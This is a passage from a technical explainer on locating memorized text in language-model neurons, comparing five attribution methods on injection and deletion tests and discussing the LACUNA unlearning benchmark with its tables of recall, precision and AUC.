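An L0 penalty is difficult to train with because it counts nonzero gates. The count stays the same when a gate moves from 0.4 to 0.3 and changes only when the gate reaches 0, so it provides no useful gradient. Trying every combination of open and closed gates is also impossible, since 524,288 neurons have 2^524,288 combinations.

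Louizos and colleagues solved this by making the gates random and training their probabilities. They wanted smaller networks and trained the gates together with the weights. In one test, training cut a handwritten-digit classifier from 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to 266, 88 and 33, with an error rate of 1.8%. Chang and colleagues freeze the model's weights and train only the gates, on one memorized sequence at a time.

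Each neuron has one trainable number a_i, called its location, which Chang and colleagues write as log m_i. At every training step, the method draws a gate value for each neuron as follows.

1. Draw a random number u, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Compute r = sigmoid((log(u / (1 − u)) + a_i) / β). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the temperature β is a fixed setting.
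3. Stretch r from the interval (0, 1) to the interval (−0.1, 1.1) by computing 1.2r − 0.1.
4. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes exactly 0 and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

For a neuron with location 0 and a temperature of 2/3, which Louizos and colleagues used, a u of 0.05 gives an r of 0.012, a stretched value of −0.086, and a gate of 0. A u of 0.7 gives an r of 0.781 and a gate of 0.84. A u of 0.9 gives an r of 0.964, a stretched value of 1.057, and a gate of 1.

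Steps 3 and 4 turn every r below 0.083 into exactly 0 and every r above 0.917 into exactly 1. Without them, no gate would be fully open or closed, because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1. According to *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the location controls how likely the gate is to be zero, the temperature controls the shape of the distribution, and the stretch makes exact zeros and ones possible. A lower temperature moves more of the draws towards 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, each gate would be randomly set to either 0 or 1, and training would again have no gradient.

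At location 0 and temperature 2/3, a gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in 17% and fractional in 66%. If training raises the location to 3, the gate is exactly 1 in 80% of draws and exactly 0 in 1%. Fractional values become rarer as training moves a neuron's location away from zero in either direction, but they never disappear.

The randomness makes it possible to train the gates. Because u has no trainable parameters, the gate is an ordinary function of a_i once the method has drawn u, and the method can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a_i. If clipping sets the gate to exactly 0 or 1, the gradient is zero for that draw. The next draw may give a value in between, so training can still open a gate that is usually closed if the neuron matters for the sequence.

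The penalty is λ times the expected number of gates that are not exactly zero. For one neuron, the probability of a non-zero gate is

sigmoid(a_i − β · log(0.1 / 1.1))

which at temperature 2/3 is roughly sigmoid(a_i + 1.6). Once a gate is open, the penalty is the same at 0.4 as at 1, so there is nothing to gain from holding it at a fraction.

When training ends, Chang and colleagues set each neuron's score to sigmoid(a_i). Louizos and colleagues also stretch and clip this value when they use the finished network, so that gates can be exactly 0 or 1. The plain sigmoid is better for ranking neurons, because clipping would tie every neuron with a sigmoid above 0.917 at 1, and a tester who wants the top 0.5% may need to choose among them.

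A high score means that the gate is very likely to be open in a mask that still lets the model reproduce the suffix. Ranking neurons by score gives the same order as ranking them by the probability that their gates are open, since both rise with a_i. But the two values differ. At temperature 2/3, a gate with a score of 0.5 has an 83% chance of being open.

Hard Concrete removes the incentive for fractional gates but shares Slimming's other limitation, a mismatch between training and the deletion test. It trains a mask that keeps the sequence reproducible while other neurons are off, whereas the deletion test switches off the highest-scoring neurons and leaves the others on.

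### What the scores cost

Chang and colleagues timed the five methods on one sequence memorized by Pythia-6.9B, using a single RTX A6000 graphics card. The last column shows those times multiplied by 500, the number of sequences in their test set.

| Method | One sequence | 500 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | 8 hours 20 minutes |
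| Integrated Gradients | 43 minutes | 15 days |
| Zero-Out | 8.5 hours | 177 days |

The mask methods are fast because each training step updates all 524,288 gates together, so their running time depends on the number of steps and not directly on the number of neurons. The sequences can be processed in parallel, so ten cards could finish Integrated Gradients in a day and a half, but Zero-Out would still take almost 18 days.

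This order does not hold for every model. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) ran the same five methods, following Chang and colleagues' implementation, on very small models they had trained to memorize altered sequences. In a four-layer model with 814,000 parameters, trained on number sequences, Integrated Gradients took 5,552 seconds and Zero-Out took 33. In a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, Integrated Gradients took 1,004 seconds and Zero-Out took 27.

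The computation Zero-Out needs grows with the number of neurons, while that of Integrated Gradients grows with the number of layers, suffix tokens and steps. A four-layer model with 814,000 parameters probably has about 2,000 neurons, so Zero-Out would need about 2,000 runs per sequence. With 50-token suffixes and 20 steps, Integrated Gradients would need 4,000 calculations. This explains only a small part of the 168-fold difference, and the rest may come from how the code groups sequences for processing.

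Sakarvadia and colleagues left out both methods on Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters because they required too much computation. On the larger model, the other three took 6 seconds (Slimming), 21 seconds (Activations) and 58 seconds (Hard Concrete). These times are not comparable with those in the table, because Sakarvadia and colleagues looked for one set of neurons for a whole collection of memorized sequences, while Chang and colleagues looked for a separate set for each sequence.

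### Settings that change the scores

Apart from the neuron budget, Activations and Zero-Out have no settings, and Integrated Gradients has only the number of steps. Slimming's settings are the learning rate, the number of training epochs and λ. Hard Concrete has the same three plus the temperature and the starting value of the gates' locations. Both mask methods are sensitive to these settings.

The formulas suggest why. If λ is too small or training too short, most Slimming gates stay near their starting value of 1, and the top of the ranking is close to arbitrary. If λ is too large, the gates close even though the model can no longer reproduce the sequence, and their order shows little about memorization. The useful range of λ may be narrow, because in Pythia-6.9B Hard Concrete's penalty sums over more than half a million gates, while the memorization loss of a well-memorized sequence starts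 close to zero.

Sakarvadia and colleagues tuned the two mask methods over six neuron budgets and over 1, 10 and 20 training epochs. Their list of tuned settings does not include λ, the learning rate or the temperature. Given the sensitivity that Chang and colleagues found, this may have worsened the mask methods' results in Sakarvadia and colleagues' comparison, where Slimming did poorly on the Pythia models.

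Tuning adds to a method's running time, but the fast methods are still practical to tune. Trying three values for each of Slimming's three settings makes 27 combinations. Each combination takes 12 seconds per sequence, so testing them all on five sequences takes 27 minutes. The same search for Hard Concrete has 243 combinations and takes about 20 hours. Scoring 500 sequences takes another 8 hours, for a total of about 28 hours, compared with 15 days for Integrated Gradients.

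Two checks that take little compute can reveal a badly trained mask. The tester can run the model with the mask applied and check whether it still reproduces the suffix. If it doesn't, the open gates are not enough to produce the sequence, and there is no reason to trust their order. For Hard Concrete, the tester can also retrain the mask with different random draws and compare the top neurons from the two runs. A large difference would mean that the result depends partly on chance.

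### From scores to a set of neurons

The five scores are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. Zero-Out gives a change in loss, Activations a length, Integrated Gradients a share of probability, and the mask methods a number between 0 and 1. Dai and colleagues kept all neurons whose score exceeded a threshold, which works within one method but would select different numbers of neurons across methods. Chang and colleagues instead rank neurons by score and select the same top percentage for every method.

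The methods also rank neurons within each layer, because all five give higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers and the top of a single ranking of the whole model would include hardly any from the upper layers. Ranking by layer assumes that every layer contributes the same number of neurons to a memorized sequence. This assumption suits the injection test, which scatters the injected neurons at random over the layers. Nobody knows whether it is right for sequences that a model memorized in ordinary training.

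The formulas need some care with newer models. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) notes that models such as Llama and Mistral use gated linear units in their feed-forward blocks, which researchers understand less well than the two-layer blocks of BERT and GPT-2. A gated block multiplies the input by two weight matrices, applies a nonlinear function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results entry by entry before applying V.

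A tester can treat that product as h. The block's output is then still a sum of terms h_i v_i, so all five scores work as before. But the activations may behave differently because each is now the product of two numbers, and the tester would have to retune the mask methods.

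## Injecting a sequence at a known location

All five methods rank neurons, but a ranking alone does not show whether the top neurons store the memorized sequence. Checking this requires a sequence whose location in the model is already known. The injection test creates one by training a new sentence into neurons that the tester chose beforehand.

### Why a second method cannot be the reference

Boglioni and colleagues argue that it is circular to treat one method as the truth, for example the slow but direct Zero-Out, and grade the others by how far they agree with it. The comparison measures only agreement with Zero-Out, which nobody has checked against anything independent.

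Two methods can agree because they share the same bias. For example, all five give higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so any two model-wide rankings would overlap at the top even if neither method could distinguish one sequence from another. Methods can also disagree when both work as designed. Zero-Out and Slimming may do so because Zero-Out is designed to find necessary neurons and Slimming to find sufficient ones.

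Boglioni and colleagues add an objection based on the deletion results of Chang and colleagues. Most of the neurons that attribution methods find for one memorized sequence are also used for other sequences, so they would be an imprecise target in any case. The solution is to choose where the sequence will be stored before training the model on it.

### The procedure

Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences from a dataset by Onoe and colleagues (2022). Each one defines something that became widely known during 2021, such as "Gamma variant, also known as lineage P.1". GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on older data, so they cannot have already memorized the sentences.

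1. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained model.
2. Choose r% of the output vectors v_i at random from all layers together, where r is 1 or 0.1.
3. Freeze everything else and train the chosen vectors on the sentence, using the ordinary language-modelling loss, until the loss is below 0.05.
4. Run a localization method on the trained copy. The first token of the sentence is the prefix and the rest is the suffix.
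5. Take the method's top k% of neurons in each layer and compute

recall@k% = (injected neurons among the method's picks) / (all injected neurons)

Each of the 156 sentences gets its own copy of the model and its own random choice of output vectors to train, so four models and two values of r required 1,248 copies. At a loss of 0.05, a copy gives each token after the first a probability of about 95% on average, so it can recite the whole sentence from its first token. Each output vector belongs to exactly one neuron, so the list of trained vectors is also the list of correct neurons. A method's result is its average recall over the 156 sentences.

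Chang and colleagues have released the sentences and the injection script. The script specifies an earlier release ("v0") of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which matters for reproducing the numbers exactly.

### What the methods found

This table gives the recall in percent when the researchers injected a sequence into 0.1% of the neurons. The left number in each cell is the recall when the method selects k = 0.1% of the neurons, and the right number is for k = 0.5%. Random selection would find 0.1% and 0.5% of the injected neurons, respectively.

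| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 / 93.7 | 47.5 / 68.0 | 48.5 / 86.7 | 46.4 / 82.3 |
| Slimming | 58.9 / 94.4 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 48.5 / 71.0 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 / 90.9 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | not run |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.5 / 84.8 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 29.3 / 39.6 |
| Activations | 11.1 / 51.5 | 7.5 / 30.6 | 21.6 / 52.5 | 34.0 / 59.5 |

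With 1% of the neurons injected, the budgets are 1% and 5%, and random choice would find the same shares.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 / 87.4 | 29.7 / 48.1 | 34.3 / 72.1 | 36.8 / 76.4 |
| Slimming | 48.1 / 80.7 | 19.3 / 41.1 | 37.0 / 61.5 | 39.9 / 66.5 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 / 53.8 | 4.1 / 13.7 | 10.6 / 21.4 | not run |
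| Integrated Gradients | 20.5 / 49.9 | 4.3 / 13.3 | 11.6 / 23.9 | 12.8 / 27.2 |
| Activations | 3.0 / 13.3 | 2.1 / 12.0 | 7.8 / 30.5 | 7.9 / 27.3 |

Every method beats random choice, usually by a wide margin. The two mask methods are clearly ahead on the three larger models, where Hard Concrete finds roughly half of the injected neurons at an equal budget of 0.1%. Neither mask method is consistently better at equal budgets. With the larger budget, Hard Concrete does better on both Pythia models, by 11 to 13 points when the injection is 0.1%.

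Chang and colleagues rank Activations last. It does come last on the two GPT-2 models at equal budgets, but on Pythia with 0.1% injected, it beats Integrated Gradients at both budgets. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model with the larger budget, Activations finds 59.5% of the neurons, compared with 39.6% for Integrated Gradients, and is thousands of times faster. The overall ranking doesn't show this because it averages over models and injection sizes where Activations did badly.

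Model size doesn't explain how hard the task is. With 1% injected, every method does worst on GPT2-XL, although both Pythia models are larger. On the small GPT-2 with 0.1% injected, the four methods other than Activations are within six points of one another at an equal budget, so that column is little help in choosing among them.

To test whether the mask methods outperform Integrated Gradients, Chang and colleagues ran a paired t-test on the recall scores for each of the 24 combinations of model, injection size and budget. They lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/24, about 0.002, because some of the 24 tests could otherwise pass by chance. Slimming significantly outperformed Integrated Gradients in all 24 combinations. Hard Concrete did so in 23, missing the threshold only on the small GPT-2 with 0.1% injected and an equal budget, where the p-value was 0.006.

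They also checked whether the results depended on the particular sentences or on the random choice of neurons. Adding sentences about entities from 2022 and 2023 brought the total to 328 sentences, and no recall score changed by more than two points. Drawing new random neurons for every sentence changed the scores by even less, and none of the differences was significant. Both checks left out Zero-Out and used only the small GPT-2 with 0.1% injected, the setting where the methods differ least. Neither check covered GPT2-XL or Pythia, but the small standard errors for those models, about one point or less for nearly every score, make a large shift in their averages unlikely.

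### From recall to precision

A recall score does not show how many of the neurons that a method picks are wrong. The share of picks that are right is the precision, and it follows from the recall and the two percentages. Suppose a model has M neurons, the researchers inject a share r of them, and a method names a share k. The method names kM neurons in total, of which recall × rM are correct, so

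precision = (recall × rM) / (kM) = recall × r / k

Precision equals recall when the budget equals the size of the injection. If the budget is five times that size, precision cannot exceed 20%, even with perfect recall.

An injection of 0.1% changes 307 of GPT2-XL's 307,200 neurons. With 307 guesses, Hard Concrete finds 47.5%, which is 146 neurons, so 161 of its guesses are wrong. Random guessing would find fewer than one on average. Raising the budget to 1,536 guesses, or 32 per layer, lifts Hard Concrete's recall to 68.0%:

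| Budget | Neurons named | Injected neurons found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 307 | 146 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.2% | 614 | 182 | 59.1% | 29.6% |
| 0.5% | 1,536 | 209 | 68.0% | 13.6% |

The second batch of 307 guesses finds only 36 more neurons, and the next 922 find 27. That last success rate, about 3%, is still far better than chance but not much use for switching off only the correct neurons. At the largest budget, 1,327 of the named neurons are unrelated to the injection. Integrated Gradients finds 91 correct neurons with the same budget, a precision of 5.9%.

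The false positive rate, which is the share of uninjected neurons that a method names by mistake, makes the methods look much better. For Hard Concrete at the largest budget, it is 1,327 out of 306,893, or 0.4%. Precision and the false positive rate describe the same 1,536 guesses, but only one neuron in a thousand is a target, so even a rate this low means more wrong picks than right ones. Precision is the more useful measure for an operator planning to remove neurons.

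Small budgets also limit recall. The 307 injected neurons are spread unevenly over the 48 layers. Each layer has 6.4 on average, but some have three and others ten. A method that names six or seven neurons in every layer must miss some in the crowded layers. If the neurons are placed at random, even a perfect ranking would reach a recall of only about 81% to 88% at the equal budget, depending on rounding. Hard Concrete's 47.5% is therefore closer to the best possible score than it looks. At 32 neurons per layer the limit nearly disappears, so it doesn't explain why recall is only 68.0% there.

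### How far to trust the known location

The test treats all the trained vectors as correct answers, but some of them may have almost no effect on the model's output. Training changes a vector from v_i to v_i + Δv_i, which changes the output of its block by h_i Δv_i. If neuron i is nearly inactive on the sentence, h_i is close to zero, and the output barely changes even if the vector changed a lot. A good localization method would rank such a neuron low, and the test would count that as a miss.

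The injection also trains far more weights than one sentence needs. Each neuron's output vector in GPT2-XL has 1,600 entries, so injecting into 0.1% of neurons trains 491,520 weights, and injecting into 1% trains 4.9 million. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee every trained weight contributes. They lowered the injection to 0.1% partly for this reason, since all the weights are more likely to be needed when there are fewer of them. Recall rose, even though random guessing would have ten times lower recall on the smaller target. This fits their explanation but doesn't show how many inert neurons remain.

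A tester could directly measure which injected neurons are needed, because the original vectors are still available. The tester would compute the average of |h_i| · ‖Δv_i‖ over the sentence for each injected neuron, restore the original vectors of the neurons with the smallest values, and check whether the loss stays below 0.05. If it does, those neurons could be removed from the list of correct answers. Restoring neurons in groups is better than restoring them one at a time, because single restorations may not predict the effect of restoring many, just as Zero-Out's single removals fail to predict the effect of removing many neurons.

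The opposite error is also possible. Chang and colleagues argue that only the injected weights are responsible for memorizing the sentence, since no other weights changed. But reciting the sentence still depends heavily on the frozen part of the model. A definition that mentions a virus and the disease it causes draws on grammar, and in the Pythia models probably on some knowledge of the disease, that was there before the injection. A mask method looks for neurons that are enough to produce the sentence, so it can be expected to keep some of the frozen ones, which the test counts as wrong. Precision in the injection test may therefore be lower than the share of named neurons that the model uses.

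Training may also change the vectors in ways that a method can detect without detecting memorization. The Activations score includes the length of the output vector, ‖v_i‖, so if training on one sentence lengthened the injected vectors, they would rank higher for that reason alone. With fewer trainable vectors, each has to change more, which could be why Activations' recall at an equal budget rises from 2–8% with 1% injected to 7.5–34% with 0.1% injected. Chang and colleagues do not report how much the vectors lengthened, so this is a guess.

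A larger uncertainty is whether a model stores text in this way during ordinary training. The injection trains only the output vectors of randomly chosen neurons, while ordinary training also changes the attention weights and the matrix W, which determines when each neuron becomes active. The injection also repeats a single sentence until the model can recite it, whereas ordinary training shows the model each text among billions of others.

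Dentan and colleagues summarize findings by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) that suggest a quite different arrangement, in which some parts of the prefix act as triggers. When the model reads a trigger, its lower layers already hold information about a few important tokens of the suffix, and the model fills in the rest using its general language ability. A paragraph memorized this way has no compact location, because the memory is spread over many triggers and mixed with abilities the model uses for all text. A method could therefore be very good at finding scattered, artificially trained neurons and still have nothing compact to find in a real memorized paragraph.

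Lee and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they planted facts in a random part of a model. They chose 10% of the output vectors because training only those worked about as well as training all the weights, and they hoped the resulting model would behave more like a normally trained one. Enlarging an injection to make the memory less artificial also makes the target less precise. Chang and colleagues used two injection sizes, both far below 10%.

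Finally, the test covers only the injected sequences. Chang and colleagues did not include others because nobody knows which neurons hold the sequences from ordinary training. Each copy of the model contains one injected sentence, so a method that named the altered neurons for any text would have perfect recall. The test also doesn't measure how the injection affects the model's predictions on ordinary text. A vector trained only on one sentence may make that sentence's words more likely in every context, which would be a crude kind of memory and probably easy to find.

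Two changes would deal with most of this. One is to mix ordinary text into the training, so that the model has to learn the new material without getting worse at everything else. The other is to inject several texts into separate parts of the same model, to test whether a method can tell them apart.

### LACUNA

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues published in July 2026, makes both changes. It is a set of models that contain made-up personal data in known weights, for testing whether unlearning methods change those weights. Boglioni and colleagues started from two pretrained models with openly available training data, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo-3 with 7 billion.

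The personal data describes 1,200 synthetic people from an existing collection of 9,674, in wiki-style articles, forum posts, reviews and marketplace listings. Boglioni and colleagues divided the people into six groups and randomly chose a separate 5% of the model's individual weights for each group. They did not choose weights from the input embeddings, the normalization layers or the last two layers. They then continued training the models on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens of the personal data and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about that data.

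During this training, a text about a person in group 3 could update only group 3's weights, while ordinary text could update all weights. The procedure computed the gradient for every weight as usual, then set it to zero for the weights that the text wasn't allowed to update. To do this for a model with 7 billion parameters, Boglioni and colleagues stored each weight's permissions as bits in one 32-bit number, which allows up to 32 groups.

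The technique comes from research on removing capabilities from models. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues explain why blocking the gradients of weights is better than the earlier method of blocking the gradients of activations. Blocking an activation's gradient also changes the gradients of all the other weights that depend on it, and still lets some unwanted material into weights that should stay free of it.

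*Beyond Data Filtering* also sets the reserved weights to zero while the model trains on the material to keep, so that the model learns to work without them. Afterwards the operator can delete the unwanted material by zeroing those weights. LACUNA omits this training step. Its reserved weights came from a working model and ordinary text went on updating them, so they also support general abilities. LACUNA's known location is therefore where the personal data entered the model, but zeroing the weights there would also damage those abilities.

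Boglioni and colleagues used 5% per group because at 1% and 2%, neither model memorized enough of the personal data to build a test. Chang and colleagues could use 0.1% because each of their copies had to learn only one sentence. Even at 5%, the models memorized less than models trained on the same data without restrictions. After both kinds of training, scores on four standard ability benchmarks stayed within about four points of the original models' scores.

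They also trained a classifier to predict from the model's own components whether a weight had been part of the restricted training. Its F1 score was 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing, so the injection was barely detectable in the weights. A method is therefore unlikely to succeed by spotting weights that look unusual, though it might in Chang and colleagues' test, where the vectors are longer.

The amount of repetition is less realistic. If the personal data and the questions cover only the 1,200 people, the model was trained on about 2.8 million tokens for each of them. Few private individuals whose address leaks into a training corpus appear in anywhere near that much text.

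### What LACUNA measured

Three of the six groups contain data to forget and the other three contain data to keep, so the weights that hold the data to forget make up 15% of those available. The test uses email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers that the models have been shown to reproduce. In each run, the data to forget and the data to keep differ in type, because some methods did poorly when both were of the same type.

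Boglioni and colleagues measured precision with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). After unlearning, they scored each weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed the injection. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct 15% has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from the rest. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means the scores are unrelated to the location. They tried many ways of scoring the changes and reported the highest AUC for each unlearning method.

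The experiment tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers unlikely and may change any weight. MemFlex finds modules where the gradients from the data to forget and the data to keep point in different directions, and changes only those modules. AlphaEdit rewrites the V matrices of a few layers and is designed to leave other knowledge intact. For comparison, the experiment also included OracleGrad, which is given the locations of the correct weights and can change only those. Its simple objective raises the loss on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to keep.

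The table below gives the results for email addresses. Each cell shows the 1-billion-parameter model on the left and the 7-billion-parameter model on the right. The two middle columns give suffix accuracy, where the suffix is the answer. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Method | Data to forget | Data to keep | Change in MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% / 37.1% | 58.8% / 69.2% | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
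| MemFlex | 36.8% / 1.6% | 98.0% / 100% | −1.5 / −1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% / 9.8% | 100% / 100% | −1.8 / −28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% / 1.6% | 100% / 100% | −1.2 / −1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

The AUC values for the other three types of data are almost identical. No existing method exceeded 0.516, so the weights they changed were practically unrelated to the weights that held the data. The two middle columns look much better, and for MemFlex on the larger model they match OracleGrad exactly, so checking only the model's answers would not distinguish the two methods.

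Some of the damage doesn't show up in those columns either. After MemFlex, the correct tokens in the data to keep still ranked first, but the probability of the full answer fell to 1.7% in the smaller model and to roughly zero in the larger one. With OracleGrad it stayed at 99.9%. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data. Boglioni and colleagues describe SimNPO's effect on general ability as slight, which fits the smaller model's MMLU scores but not the larger one's.

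OracleGrad changed only correct weights, but its AUC is 0.915 rather than 1. If a score measures only the size of the change, all unchanged weights tie at zero and the AUC equals (1 + f)/2, where f is the share of correct weights that changed. The published AUC is the highest over all the scores, so f was at most 83%. OracleGrad therefore left at least 17% of the correct weights unchanged, even though it had perfect information about the location.

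### What the oracle result supports

To see whether the data was gone, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the models after unlearning to answer questions about other personal data that the models had memorized. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted the people, out of the 100 to be forgotten, whose data leaked at least once. For email addresses, much of the data came back after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, some after SimNPO, and the least after OracleGrad.

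Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the right weights erases data, while other changes only hide it. The evidence is weaker than the AUC gap suggests, because SimNPO, with an AUC of about 0.51, resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. The larger model generally leaked less than the smaller one, and they can't tell whether it is more robust or their attack is too simple for it.

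The comparison also lacks a control. OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its objective, in how many weights it may change, and in where those weights are. Boglioni and colleagues do not report a run with the same objective on a random 15% of weights. Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison on their own models and found no difference in the balance between forgetting and keeping.

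In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the output of every feed-forward block to match that of a model that had never learned the material. The randomly chosen vectors reproduced that model's outputs about as well as the vectors that held the material. A block's output is a sum, so a change in one set of vectors can cancel what another set contributes. Cancelling a contribution does not erase it, and Lee and colleagues did not try to recover the data afterwards. An experiment combining their random control with LACUNA's recovery attack would test whether targeting the right location makes unlearning more durable.

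LACUNA's low scores for existing methods also need careful interpretation, because its design makes a good score nearly impossible for some of them. The correct weights are scattered individually, so they make up about 15% of any layer, module or neuron. A method that picks whole modules can reach an AUC above 0.5 only if it also changes the correct weights more than their neighbours within each module. Boglioni and colleagues checked the precision inside the modules that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had edited, and it was no better. They ran AlphaEdit on layers that earlier work had recommended and skipped its localization step, so its score of 0.500 provides very little evidence about causal tracing.

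LACUNA as released does not suit the five methods that Chang and colleagues compared, because those methods identify neurons and in LACUNA every neuron is equally correct. But Boglioni and colleagues also tried assigning whole neurons and whole attention heads to each group, and the models memorized the data about as well as with single weights. They preferred single weights because assigning them makes no assumption about a model's architecture. A tester who wants to grade neuron rankings could use the version with whole neurons and train on ordinary text alongside the personal data, as LACUNA does. The tester could then score each method by recall and precision on one group's neurons, using the other groups as the comparison.

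## Removing neurons and measuring what is forgotten

The injection test checks whether a method finds neurons that a tester deliberately trained. When a model memorizes a text in ordinary training, the correct neurons are unknown, so the deletion test removes the neurons the method selects and measures what the model forgets.

### The procedure

Chang and colleagues ran this test on 100 sequences memorized by GPT2-XL and 500 memorized by each of two Pythia models, following the same steps for every sequence.

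1. Run the localization method on the target and rank the neurons within each layer by attribution score.
2. Take the top 0.1% or 0.5% of every layer except the lowest.
3. Set the activations of those neurons to zero.
4. Measure suffix accuracy on the target again.
5. With the same neurons still off, measure suffix accuracy on all the other memorized sequences in the test set.
6. With the neurons still off, measure perplexity on 2,048 random texts from the Pile.
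7. Switch the neurons back on and start again with the next target.

Write N(x) for the neurons that a method names for the target x. The two main results are then

forgetting(x) = (accuracy on x with all neurons) − (accuracy on x without N(x))

collateral damage(x) = average, over every other sequence y, of (accuracy on y with all neurons) − (accuracy on y without N(x))

Both are in percentage points, and one point is about half a token on a 48-token suffix. Chang and colleagues average each result over all targets. They also record the change in Levenshtein distance, which accounts for partly correct tokens.

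They skip the lowest layer because removing neurons there damages every memorized sequence, whichever one the method was targeting. This is sensible, but it means the test cannot detect anything the lowest layer stores about a particular sequence.

The perplexity in step 6 is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. This table gives each model's starting point. The neuron counts follow from the layer sizes and the two budgets.

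| | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with neurons removed | 47 of 48 | 31 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Neurons removed at 0.1% | about 300 | about 320 | about 510 |
| Neurons removed at 0.5% | about 1,500 | about 1,590 | about 2,540 |
| Suffix accuracy before removal | 99.3% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Perplexity before removal | 10.18 | 5.58 | 5.24 |

Chang and colleagues use the absolute change in perplexity, which is hard to compare across models. A rise of 0.5 in perplexity is an increase in loss of 0.09 for Pythia-6.9B but only 0.05 for GPT2-XL, because GPT2-XL starts from a higher perplexity. GPT2-XL did not train on the Pile and tokenizes text differently from Pythia, so even the starting perplexities measure slightly different things. The change in loss, or the percentage change in perplexity, would allow a fairer comparison.

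Perplexity is also insensitive to the damage that matters most here, the forgetting of memorized sequences. Fewer than 1% of the random Pile texts that Chang and colleagues screened passed their filters for memorization, so a sample of 2,048 contains perhaps 10 or 20 such texts. An ablation could make the model forget several tokens of every memorized sequence and barely change average perplexity on ordinary text. Steps 5 and 6 therefore measure different things, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

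### Why zero ablation is the stricter test

Zero ablation gives the tester far less freedom than the gradient-based edits that Hase and colleagues studied, so Chang and colleagues take a successful deletion as evidence of a correct localization. In GPT2-XL, a method with a budget of 0.5% selects about 1,500 neurons, each with an output vector of 1,600 entries. An editor who can retrain those vectors has 2.4 million numbers to adjust until the model stops producing the sequence, while a tester who can only zero the selected neurons has nothing to adjust. If those neurons contribute nothing to the sequence, zeroing them can't erase it except by damaging the model generally, which steps 5 and 6 would expose.

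The argument has a gap because there are so many sets of neurons to choose from. A GPT2-XL layer has 6,400 neurons, which gives about 10⁸⁶ possible sets of 32. A search through them might find a set that doesn't store the sequence, but whose removal still breaks it and spares the others by upsetting a delicate balance in the model.

None of the five methods searches this way. Zero-Out comes closest, but it removes one neuron at a time and doesn't use the other sequences. The argument therefore holds for Chang and colleagues' comparison, but it would not hold for a mask trained directly to make the model fail on a target while penalizing harm elsewhere, which is how Chen and colleagues found their privacy neurons. The deletion test is close to the training objective of such a mask, so a good result would be little evidence about storage unless the tester also measured harm to sequences that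 weren't used to train the mask.

Zeroing has a second weakness. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that many neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so zeroing them gives the layers above an input unlike any in training, and the resulting harm may have little to do with how important the neurons were. Part of both the measured forgetting and the measured damage may come from this disturbance.

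### Results at equal budgets

Removing the 0.5% of neurons in each layer of Pythia-6.9B that Hard Concrete selects lowers suffix accuracy on the target sequence by 57.7 points, or about 28 of the 48 tokens. Accuracy on the other memorized sequences falls by 14.7 points, or about 7 tokens each. When Integrated Gradients selects the same number of neurons, accuracy falls by 32.3 points on the target and 4.9 on the others.

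The 57.7-point fall leaves accuracy at 42.0%, close to what Eichin and colleagues found for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on texts it had never memorized. The average target in Pythia-6.9B has therefore lost most or all of the accuracy that memorization added. Because a larger model should guess unmemorized text better, the last few points of the fall may reflect damage to ordinary language ability instead of forgetting.

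Removing the neurons also does a lot of damage to the model's recall of other sequences. If a quarter of those sequences had suffered as badly as the target and the rest had not changed, the average loss would be 14.4 points, almost exactly what Chang and colleagues measured. A loss of about seven tokens in nearly every sequence would give a similar average, so we cannot tell from the average which pattern occurred. Either way, Hard Concrete at this budget fails the second requirement of a localization test by a wide margin. Even the 4.9-point loss for Integrated Gradients means two or three wrong tokens in a typical sequence, which is enough to stop a model from reproducing it word for word.

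Chang and colleagues compared the two mask methods with Integrated Gradients on forgetting alone, using paired t-tests across the target sequences. The table gives the p-values. The significance threshold is 0.05/6, or about 0.008, because there are six combinations of model and budget.

| Method and budget | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
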